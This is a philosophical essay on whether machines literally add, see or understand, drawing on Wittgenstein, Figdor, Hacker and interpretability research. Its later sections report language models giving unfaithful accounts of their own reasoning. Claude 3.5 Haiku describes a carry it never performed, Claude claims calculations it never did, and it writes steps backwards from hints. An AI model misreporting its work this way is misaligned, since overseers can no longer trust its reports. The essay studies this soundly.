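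Paraphrase is an imperfect way to pick out metaphors. Marchesin points out that explanations of "Juliet is the sun" tend to be figurative too, for instance that she makes Romeo's life bright. The phrase "the legs of a table" began as a metaphor, but nobody has a plainer term for them. Kindi (2009), in *Second Thoughts on Wittgenstein's Secondary Sense*, thinks Diamond chose the wrong test. On Kindi's reading, Wittgenstein's point was that speakers can choose whether to use a metaphor but cannot help using a word in a secondary sense. Diamond saw "no harm" in calling a secondary use metaphorical in some sense, as long as people remember the differences.

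Kindi also discusses how "fat" can keep its old meaning in a new use, as Wittgenstein says it does, when he generally explained the meaning of a word as its use. Kindi answers that the new use depends on the old one for its meaning. Someone who calls Wednesday fat may have a peculiar experience when she thinks of that day, but "fat" got its meaning from years of talk about people and pigs. If "the calculator adds" works in the same way, "adds" means the same thing there as when people say it of a clerk.

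The doll in pain differs from the fat Wednesday because children decide that the doll has hurt her leg, while nobody decides to find Wednesday fat. Marchesin calls the children's use stipulative for this reason. Children can also act on what they say about the doll by fetching a bandage, but calling Wednesday fat doesn't lead to any such action. Some people share the inclination to call Wednesday fat and others can't make sense of it, and neither group is mistaken.

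A shopkeeper who says that the calculator has added up the bill isn't pretending, as the children are, and feels no urge to say something odd, as Wittgenstein did. Every customer understands him. Wittgenstein's closest example is calculating in the head, which Kindi lists among the secondary uses. A pupil either did the sum in her head or she didn't, and her teacher can say which without playing a game.

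### Three tests

Diamond's standard gives one test for a secondary use, which is that the speaker can't put the remark in other words. "The calculator added 7 and 5" fails this test. It can be rephrased as "the calculator displayed the total of 7 and 5" or, without mentioning arithmetic, "certain key presses made certain segments light up". But that doesn't make the remark a metaphor, because literal statements can be paraphrased too. For example, "the clerk added the figures" can become "the clerk worked out their total".

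"The robot sees the cup" is harder to paraphrase. An engineer may say that light from the cup changed the camera's readings and that the program classified them as a cup. But people who say the robot sees the cup also expect it to steer round the cup, reach for it when told to, and stop if someone covers the cup with a cloth. A full paraphrase would have to list all such expectations, and the list has no obvious end. The same is true of "the dog sees the cup", which nobody takes for a metaphor.

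A remark can also be figurative without being a metaphor. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) proposes that when scientists say the brain thinks, "brain" stands for the whole human being, much as "hands" stands for sailors in "all hands on deck". One could similarly take "the calculator added up the bill" to mean that the shopkeeper added it up with the calculator's help. This explanation doesn't work for a driverless car in the desert, because no person saw the ditch that the car avoided.

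Another test is zeugma, the comic effect of using a word once in two senses, as in "she put out the fire and a second novel". Linguists take this effect as a sign that the word has two senses. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?*, asks whether "prefers" would produce zeugma if it covered a person and a nerve cell in one sentence. "The clerk and the calculator both added up the bill" sounds normal, and so, probably, does "the child and the robot both saw the cup". "My uncle and Wednesday are both fat" sounds comic, and so does "the baby and the doll are both in pain", unless a child says it during a game.

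The sentence becomes funny again if the speaker adds a word about feeling, as in "the clerk added up the bill reluctantly, and so did the calculator". But "the clerk fell downstairs indignantly, and so did her suitcase" is funny for the same reason, and clerks and suitcases fall in exactly the same sense. The joke therefore doesn't show that the clerk and the calculator never did the same thing, though a supporter of the argument from feeling may take it that way. The test is also weak here because, if Wittgenstein is right that "fat" keeps its meaning when he applies it to Wednesday, the joke about the uncle shows that such a sentence can be funny without containing an ambiguous word.

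The remaining test is whether the remark can be true or false. "The calculator added the numbers" is false if the user pressed × by mistake, or if the machine only retrieved a stored figure. "The robot saw the cup" is false if the cup was behind a box. Nobody could correct Wittgenstein in this way for being inclined to call Wednesday fat. Children do correct one another about dolls ("no, she's better now"), but only by the rules of their game. The test doesn't exclude every metaphor, since "the table has a broken leg" can also be false.

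| Remark | Can a speaker put it in other words? | Can one verb or adjective cover both cases without a joke? | Can it be flatly true or false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator adds | Yes | Yes, with a clerk | Yes |
| The robot sees the cup | In part | Probably, with a child | Yes |
| The pupil added it in her head | Only with near-synonyms | Yes, with a pupil who used paper | Yes |
| The doll is in pain | Not within the game | Only within the game | Only within the game |
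| Wednesday is fat | No | No | No |

The tests disagree most about the calculator. Someone who relied on paraphrase alone might call "adds" a convenient shorthand for talk of keys and displays, while the other two tests suggest that it is an ordinary literal verb. The paraphrase test gives no clear answer for the robot. Neither machine comes out like Wednesday on any of the tests, so a supporter of the secondary-sense view shouldn't rest the view on that example or on the impossibility of paraphrase. She can still appeal to the order in which people come to understand the two uses of "add", though calculating in the head shows that a use can come second without being a pretence.

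### Verbs that scientists use

Biologists have long used psychological verbs for things that are neither people nor machines. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell in the visual system as "preferring" a slit of light of a particular width and orientation. Others have reported that plants and fruit flies decide. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, points out that these verbs appear in peer-reviewed reports that otherwise read like reports of any other discovery. She thinks readers should take the verbs literally unless they have a reason not to.

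Figdor compares two verbs of motion. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, because pirouetting is what ballet dancers do. But the earth literally rotates, and so does a dancer when she pirouettes. Figdor argues from research in linguistics that many psychological verbs are more like "rotate". If they applied literally only to human beings, they should all be like "pirouette". She says that verbs typically keep referring to the same activity even when very different things do it, which is less true of nouns.

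Figdor developed this view, which she calls Literalism, in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*. Her paper *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* explains that the view doesn't require the scientists' reports to be true. If no fruit fly has ever decided anything, she claims, then "the fly decided" is false in the way any mistaken report is false, and "decide" still refers to the same capacity in flies as in people. She limits the claim to living things for now, but says this limit comes from evidence, not logic, and that advances in artificial intelligence may remove it.

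If "see" works like "rotate" in her comparison, a robot can see without resembling a person in other ways. People already say that the mantis shrimp sees, though its eyes are very unlike ours. "Calculate" might be closer to "pirouette". Perhaps only someone who can follow a rule and make mistakes in applying it can calculate, as only a dancer can pirouette. The linguistic evidence about verbs in general can't show which kind of verb "calculate" is.

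According to a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor reached Literalism partly by rejecting three other readings of the scientists' statements, as nonsense, metaphor or technical uses. In *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she treats the technical reading as the strongest competitor. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post defends a version of it, saying that neuroscientists who talk of a cell's preference mean only that it fires at different rates for different stimuli, and that they would drop the word and show a graph to anyone who misunderstood. Figdor replies that people who give "prefer" a lesser meaning for cells need a principle for drawing the line, and that the principles on offer assume from the start that human capacities are the real ones. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, argues that her own defence of Literalism also begs the question.

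According to the review, the elimination leaves out a possibility. A capacity in another species might be different from ours without being a lesser version of it, and the same word could then cover both. The review's example of echolocation also bears on the order in which people learn words. Donald Griffin discovered echolocation in bats, and at first people thought the word didn't apply to human beings. There is now some evidence that people can echolocate too, in their own way, and nobody says that they do so only in a secondary sense. So we can't conclude that a use is second-rate just because it came later.

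Figdor's main evidence about flies comes from the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical model of choosing between two options. In this model, a running total of evidence starts between two thresholds and moves up or down in small, partly random steps. Its average speed towards one threshold is called the drift. When the total reaches a threshold, the subject makes the corresponding choice. If the options are hard to tell apart, the drift is slower, so choices take longer and more of them are wrong. Psychologists built the model for people. DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two odours and found that the flies were slower and less accurate when the strengths were similar, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

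Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, answers that one model can fit two different kinds of thing. Engineers use the equations of fluid dynamics to predict motorway traffic, because density and rate of flow are related in the same way in traffic and in fluids, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Models of decision-making other than the drift-diffusion model describe someone who sets a goal, recalls the options and picks a rule for comparing them, and nobody has successfully applied these to flies. Figdor herself accepts that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, there would be good scientific reasons to deny that the water was deciding.

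Drayson's reply is strong against any argument that infers a shared mental capacity directly from a shared equation. It would also block a quick argument that a calculator does what a clerk does because the same arithmetic describes both. But her example partly supports Figdor's point about verbs. Traffic flows even though it isn't a liquid, and "the river and the traffic were both flowing slowly" doesn't read as a pun. Similarly, a fly could decide without being a thinker, and a robot could see without being an animal, if those verbs require as little as "flow" does. Drayson's other models of decision-making give some reason to think that "decide" requires more.

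### Whether use can settle what is possible

Hacker holds that questions of sense come before questions of truth. In the statement reprinted by Leiter Reports, he says that a sentence that makes no sense, such as "the brain thinks", "can be neither true nor false". He asks whether a brain could be opinionated, or whether someone could disagree with his own brain. One reader answered the questions in order, writing that if he is his brain, then his brain is opinionated because he is, and it speaks English because he does. These answers assume that a person is a brain, which Hacker would deny, but they show that someone who has a theory can answer a list of odd questions without embarrassment.

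In the same discussion, the philosopher Charles Pigden called it obviously false that "the brain thinks" is meaningless. He argued that a theory of meaning has to explain why people find some strings of words meaningful and others not, so a theory is wrong if it classes as nonsense a sentence that scientists write and readers understand. He added that "the brain thinks" has a meaning by Hacker's own principles, since Hacker holds that the meaning of words lies in their use and psychologists widely use these words. Another reader replied on Hacker's behalf that words may get all their meaning from use without every use giving them meaning.

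Dennett objected to the sharp division between sense and truth. *Do Brains Think?* reports that he asked whether answers to conceptual questions aren't also true or false. He called his reply to Bennett and Hacker "Philosophy as Naïve Anthropology". Someone who states what English speakers can and can't say is making a claim about a population, and he may be wrong if he consults only himself.

Even if Hacker had reported the rules correctly, they would govern only what people say. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, and a strict speaker in 1850 might have called "they split the atom" a contradiction. Physicists later did what we now describe in those words. Similarly, a rule that restricts "sees" to living things can't prevent a robot from having whatever a dog has when it sees. At most, people would have to use another word for it.

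Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists may redefine a word, as physicists did with "atom". But they argue that neuroscientists who say the brain sees or decides usually don't redefine these words, and still draw conclusions that depend on the old meaning. Bennett and Hacker therefore don't excuse such talk as harmless metaphor. Their example is the question of how the brain combines information about colour, shape and movement into a single picture. In their view, the brain makes no picture but enables a person to see what is in front of her, so scientists who look for the place where the brain assembles the picture are looking for something that doesn't exist.

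This suggests a way to check talk about machines by looking at what people infer from it. Someone who says that a calculator adds, and concludes that the display will show the total, is right. If he also concludes that the calculator must know what numbers are, he is relying on what is true of clerks who add. But a bad inference shows that somebody has misunderstood a sentence, not that the sentence is meaningless, so Pigden's objection stands. Quine's doubt about separating questions of language from questions of fact also remains. In his review of Bennett and Hacker, Geert Keil complains that they dismiss this doubt in a single footnote.

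### What people say about robots

Dennett's charge of naive anthropology is a reason to ask people how they use these words. In "Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience" (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and grasping arms. In one story, it obeyed an instruction to move the red box and left boxes of other colours alone. In another, the box gave it an electric shock, and it let go and moved away. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the robot saw red or felt pain. People without training in philosophy tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both.

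This is awkward for anyone who says that the ordinary use of "see" is tied to feeling, because the participants were willing to say that a robot could see without saying that it could feel. They may have been less willing to separate smelling from feeling. Sytsma and Machery found that people more readily said the robot smelled isoamyl acetate, a chemical whose name meant little to them, than that it smelled banana or vomit. They proposed that people don't attribute to a robot states they think of as pleasant or unpleasant. This fits Schubert's contrast between odours and colours.

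The choice of chemical makes the result harder to interpret, because isoamyl acetate is largely what gives bananas their smell. A robot that detected the smell of bananas would be responding to much the same molecules as a robot that detected isoamyl acetate. The participants' answers therefore depended on what the words brought to mind, so the difference in their answers is evidence about their associations more than about robots.

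Later researchers challenged both findings. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan argued in 2013 that the answers depend on what people take the robot's function to be, not on whether the state is pleasant. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said "saw" because the questionnaire offered nothing weaker. When they also let people say that the robot "detected" the colour, fewer said that it "saw" it. The original participants may have used "saw" to mean only "detected", without expressing an opinion about whether the robot perceived anything.

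Surveys about language models have the same difficulty with wording. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 American adults gave ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating for its capacity to have experiences. Anyone who thought there was even a faint possibility could give such a rating. People who used ChatGPT more tended to rate it higher. When the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked whether any existing AI was already sentient, only about one in five said yes. Someone could consistently rate ChatGPT above the minimum and not say yes to the second question. Neither survey included a question about whether a model sees a picture or adds a column of figures, and both collected their answers in 2023, so opinions may have changed since.

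If most people would say that a robot responding to a red box "sees" it, then a philosopher who says that nobody would is wrong. Majority usage could also confirm Turing's prediction about how people would come to talk about machines. Researchers could show with enough surveys over the years that a word had changed its meaning, for instance if children began to explain "adding" by pointing to a calculator.

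A count of answers can't show which sense people had in mind, because someone who says "yes, the robot saw red" may be using the word in a primary, secondary or loose sense. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask participants whether the robot could also have been dazzled by the red box or mistaken it for an orange one, and whether they would still say it saw the box after learning that it had only matched a number from the camera against a list. Even unanimous answers would show only what people mean by "see" and what they believe about robots, and they could all be wrong about the robot, as people once were when they called whales fish.

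## What language and vision models do when they add, describe and explain

Zoologists examined whales and found that they aren't fish. Researchers can also examine a language model, by recording the numbers inside it while it answers a question. The four positions differ on what to look for. Hauser would compare the model's procedure with one that a person could follow. A Wittgensteinian would ask whether the model can justify and correct its answers, and Sunday Grève would ask how much of the surrounding human practice it shares. Searle would not expect anything inside the model to settle the matter, since he held that its symbols have meaning only for the people who use it.

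### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Nobody had programmed it to add. The researchers found that it had neither memorised tables of sums nor picked up the method that children learn at school, two possibilities that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes.

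The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first, using units called features that often respond to one recognisable thing. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see which ones activated each feature. Then they traced how features strengthened one another as the model completed "36+59=", and found two main parallel paths.

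| Stage | Path for rough size | Path for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the two numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Features of the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Features of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a one. A pupil needs the carry because she works out the tens separately, whereas the rough path estimates the whole sum at once. The estimate has to be within about five of the correct sum, because 90, for example, is as close to 85 as to 95.

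Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this description by suppressing some of the model's features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 should give a sum ending in 2. The last-digit path therefore affects the answer, but the process is messier than it looks in the table. The researchers also say that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

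Unlike the pupil who copies "12" from the answer page, Haiku reaches intermediate results, and its answer depends on them. It can also reach such a result without giving it as the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, some features push the model towards answering 9, while others use the 9 as a step towards 27. These findings help Hauser's case. A person could add by estimating the total, looking up its last digit and choosing the number that fits both. If that counts as calculating, Hauser can say that Haiku calculates too. But the weakness in his argument about Cal remains, because the person knows that the symbols are figures.

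The researchers also found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number, which ends in 6, to the year before the journal's first volume, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Goodfire, an AI research company, describes a similar case in the model Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February.

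Unlike a pocket calculator, Haiku connects numerals with dates and prices, which gives the numerals something like the use outside mathematics that Wittgenstein required. This supports Dennett's view that the more connections a machine has, the fewer sensible ways there are to interpret it. It doesn't affect Searle's position, on which "August" and "1995" are just more symbols. A Wittgensteinian can also object that the model connects numerals with words about chairs and not with the chairs themselves, which children handle when they learn to count.

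### The model's account of carrying the one

The researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before, so its reply was wrong. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this happened because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through adjustments that directly improved its answers.

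Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want a justification of the answer or a record of how it was reached. If a pupil answers 95 at once and then recites the school method, her teacher may be satisfied, because the method shows that 95 is right. Haiku's reply justifies the answer equally well and fails only as a record, so a Wittgensteinian who cares about justification has less reason to hold the reply against the model than first appears.

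A pupil who says that she carried the one may have written a small 1 above the tens column or said "carry one" to herself. If she did, her statement is true, even if a neuroscientist finds nothing in her brain that looks like carrying. Haiku had written only "95" before it was asked how it got the answer, so its statement could be true only of its internal processing, and nothing there matched.

This result counts against taking a model's explanation as proof that it worked something out in the way described. It fits Bennett and Hacker's formula that a computer's results coincide with those of correct, rule-governed work, since Haiku's explanation also coincides with a good pupil's. But it doesn't refute Hauser, because Cal gives no explanations and Wittgenstein's calculating prodigies can't say how they reach their answers.

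Some of the accounts that models give of their own working are accurate. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they could find no trace. If given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led there. Anthropic borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for producing an answer without caring whether it is true. But the experiment didn't measure whether Claude cared, and it might care just as little when its working is sound.

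Later researchers have tried to find out how often such accounts can be trusted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to altered versions of the question. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. But one model explained its choice in a question about swerving to avoid pedestrians, then made a choice that didn't fit the explanation when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

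An explanation can pass this test and still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. Haiku's account of carrying the one would help someone predict its answers to other sums, because the school method gives the right totals. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers use several indirect measures of whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, and that these can give different results.

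Other researchers ask whether a model has any access to its own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can give models this ability, and whether a model can then describe its own mechanisms better than a method based on another model could. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test. The experimenters change a model's hidden activity at a known position, leave its input text unchanged, and ask the model where the change was. To pass, the model must give a correct answer that depends on the change and comes from a representation of the internal state, not from a direct translation of that state into words. They think their results support a functional kind of self-monitoring. A model might have this and still misdescribe how it does sums, much as someone can notice a ringing in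 her ears without knowing how she recognises faces.

### Steps written before the answer

Haiku described its steps after answering. When a model writes out its steps first, it continues from that text, so a written carry might affect the total. Dalton (2026) tested this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of its training.

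Dalton first looked for carries inside the model using probes, which are simple statistical programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. The probes detected the carries. Yao Yan had reported in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) that probes could also read carries and digit sums in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

To test whether the model used the information the probes had detected, Dalton transferred activity from one sum to another. The sums in each pair differed in whether a one was carried into a particular column, and were chosen so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one transfer method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases, and another never did. Dalton accepts that these methods may have targeted the wrong part of the network, or that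 the model may spread a carry over many parts of it.

The written steps had a clearer effect. Only the fully trained version became significantly more accurate when it wrote out its working, gaining 6.2 percentage points. Its working also helped the two earlier versions more than their own did. Dalton then blocked the models from using particular lines of text. Blocking the line where a carry was added made little more difference than blocking a random line, perhaps because the carry also appeared in the line before. Blocking both lines caused the fully trained version to make more errors than blocking a random pair. It also got other digits wrong, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

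A clerk who loses the slip on which she wrote her carries may be in a similar position. Dalton's results therefore support the view that machines can work out a result as well as produce one. A model that answers at once and then makes up an account of carrying is doing something different from a model that writes down a carry and relies on it. Sunday Grève has more reason to count the second as arithmetic, since people originally called work with pen and paper "computing". The results don't affect the argument from feeling, because a written step can guide the next one whether or not the model has anything like concern for the total.

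### Sums that nobody has done

The philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein a puzzle about what it takes to follow a rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 right and 5 wrong. Quus fits only the sums she has already done, whereas Gipps's doubled numerals fit every possible sum.

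A model's training text is also a limited record of past use. Barman and colleagues argue that good scores on more examples can't show which rule a model has learned, and that researchers should also look at how it applies a rule. They gave models written instructions to add the last digits of two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat. On 100 sums with five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 totals right but followed the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. On sums with 35 digits, it got 39 totals right.

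As with Haiku, a correct answer didn't show that the model had used the stated method. But a person who finds the instructions clumsy might also add in her own way and fill in the steps carelessly, and few people could repeat them 35 times without a slip. Kripke's puzzle also applies to people as well as models. If no limited set of answers can show that a person means plus, even a perfect score on a test of this kind can't show that a model does. Mistakes alone also can't show whether a model has learned a different rule or applied the right one badly.

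Kripke himself answered that an extension of a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test meets only a fixed record of earlier judgments. Their objection supports the Wittgensteinian view of rules and is a fair description of a test. It is less true of a chatbot whose users dispute its answers. The question there is again whether the chatbot takes part in the correction or its users merely get different output from it.

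The models in this experiment were not the strongest of their time, and an argument against machines based on their errors would soon be out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. None of the four positions implies that machines will fail at mathematics.

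### From a photograph to a sentence

Software often cuts a picture into square patches for a model. In one common arrangement, the picture is a grid of 224 by 224 points, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Squares of 16 by 16 points make 196 patches, each with 768 numbers. A network turns each patch into a list of numbers that also includes information about where the patch was. As further layers combine the lists, the list for a patch containing the curved white edge of a cup comes to depend on the rest of the cup as well. Another step converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for words.

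*Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, 2022) gives the example of Flamingo, a model that answers general questions about photographs. But a right answer doesn't show that such a model used the photograph. If someone asks what colour the banana is, "yellow" is a good guess even without the photograph.

To test whether a model is looking at a picture or guessing, an experimenter can ask it the same questions without the picture. If it still does much better than chance, it is getting answers from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge, and its score with pictures overstates how much it uses them. The experimenter can also keep the wording and change the picture, for instance by showing a blue banana or a dog with five legs. If the answers change to match the new picture, the picture caused the change.

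She can also test the model by asking about a photograph she hasn't supplied. A person would say there is nothing to look at. A model that prints "I can see three cups" has produced a report of seeing with nothing to see, much as Haiku's output described a carry that never took place. If it prints that the picture is missing, it has at least distinguished a missing picture from a supplied one, but a printer that signals an empty paper tray makes the same kind of distinction.

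A model that passed all these tests would detect cups in the sense everyone accepts, because its answers would depend reliably on whether cups were there. Dennett could go further and credit it with beliefs about the cups if this helped predict what it did. A higher score would not change the mind of a Wittgensteinian who looks for more than printed sentences, or of someone who ties perceiving to feeling.

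In *MACHINES OF MEANING*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) require a machine to learn for itself how its symbols are connected with things, through experience guided by its goals. They discuss Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that used sensors to build a model of its surroundings and make plans. Its programmers had worked out those connections, so the meaning came from the programmers. A vision model could partly meet the standard, because it learns in training which arrangements of colour go with the word "cup". But it usually learns this from pictures and text that people have collected, and not because it needed a cup for anything.

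### Whether models can acquire meaning

Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 that machines can understand language. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), who reject his argument in *Why machines do not understand*, report that he distinguishes two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns which sentences follow from which, as "the table is under the cup" follows from "the cup is on the table". Referential semantics concerns how words relate to things and situations. Søgaard holds that language models already have inferential semantics and could learn referential semantics with sensors, and he imagines a machine that does so with a radio and a camera. He also holds that having semantics is enough for understanding.

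Landgrebe and Smith reply that the connections between sentences in a text are only traces of what people meant when they wrote them. A model records patterns in these traces, but only a human reader can recover the meaning. They think calling the patterns "inferential semantics" just gives syntax a new name. They compare this to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and claiming to fly.

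In one experiment in the Anthropic study, Haiku answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model activated features for Texas on the way to this answer, and that it also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So its answer depended on an intermediate step, as the conclusion of an inference depends on a premise. This supports the first half of Søgaard's case. Landgrebe and Smith, who say that inference is "an exclusively human capability", can still call the step a pattern among symbols. But if they mean that nothing a machine does could count as inference, they are not reporting a discovery about machines.

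Landgrebe and Smith also cite Searle for the claim that the syntactic operations of machines don't depend on an observer, though Searle withdrew that claim in 1990. They don't need it, since their main claim is that the meaning of a machine's symbols depends on people. Their separate argument against referential semantics is that a machine would need a will to understand the world, and that no machine can have one because nobody can model a will mathematically. A camera would therefore not help a machine understand the world, but the argument is only as strong as that claim about mathematics.

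Nunes and Antunes prefer to ask which programs can understand, and in what ways. They observe that an artificial heart is more than a simulation, because it pumps blood. Following Chalmers, they hold that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that simulated a clerk adding up a bill would produce the total. Hauser would say that the program had calculated. A Wittgensteinian would answer that it had reproduced the result and the steps, but not the life in which they matter.

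In *From Calculus to Language Game*, Durt separates transforming symbols from understanding what they mean. People use "information" for facts that mean something to them, for numbers that represent nature, and for distinct states that a machine can change by fixed procedures. Durt holds that information technology deals directly only with these states, and that people supply the rest by interpreting them. A machine might print a novel without understanding it, but if nobody could read it, the printout would be only black dots on paper.

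This is close to Searle's view, but Durt also criticises the Chinese room. Searle assumed that a book of instructions could produce good answers in Chinese, and Durt finds such a book no easier to make sense of than a talking teapot. Conversation involves what Durt calls creative rule-following, which draws on people's bodies, minds and culture, whereas a calculus needs only rigid rules.

Language models now hold long conversations, although nobody wrote them a book of rules for doing so. Once a model has been trained, a person could in principle work through its arithmetic by hand, using dice for any random choices. A printed list of the model's numbers would then be much like Searle's book, so there is now much less reason to doubt, as Durt does, that such a book is possible. Durt can still deny that the person, or the model, follows rules creatively. To support this, he would have to say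 what is missing from a conversation that its human participant finds satisfactory, and he could point to the shared life that the Wittgensteinians also appeal to.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco conclude that we can explain what present machines do without supposing that they understand anything. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that machines lack understanding, because an account of a clerk's nerves and muscles could also leave out her understanding. Correct answers to sums don't show that machines understand either, if Durt is right that following rigid rules doesn't require understanding. A machine could then add 36 and 59 correctly without understanding anything, while a child who is beginning to understand numbers might forget to carry the 1 and get 85.
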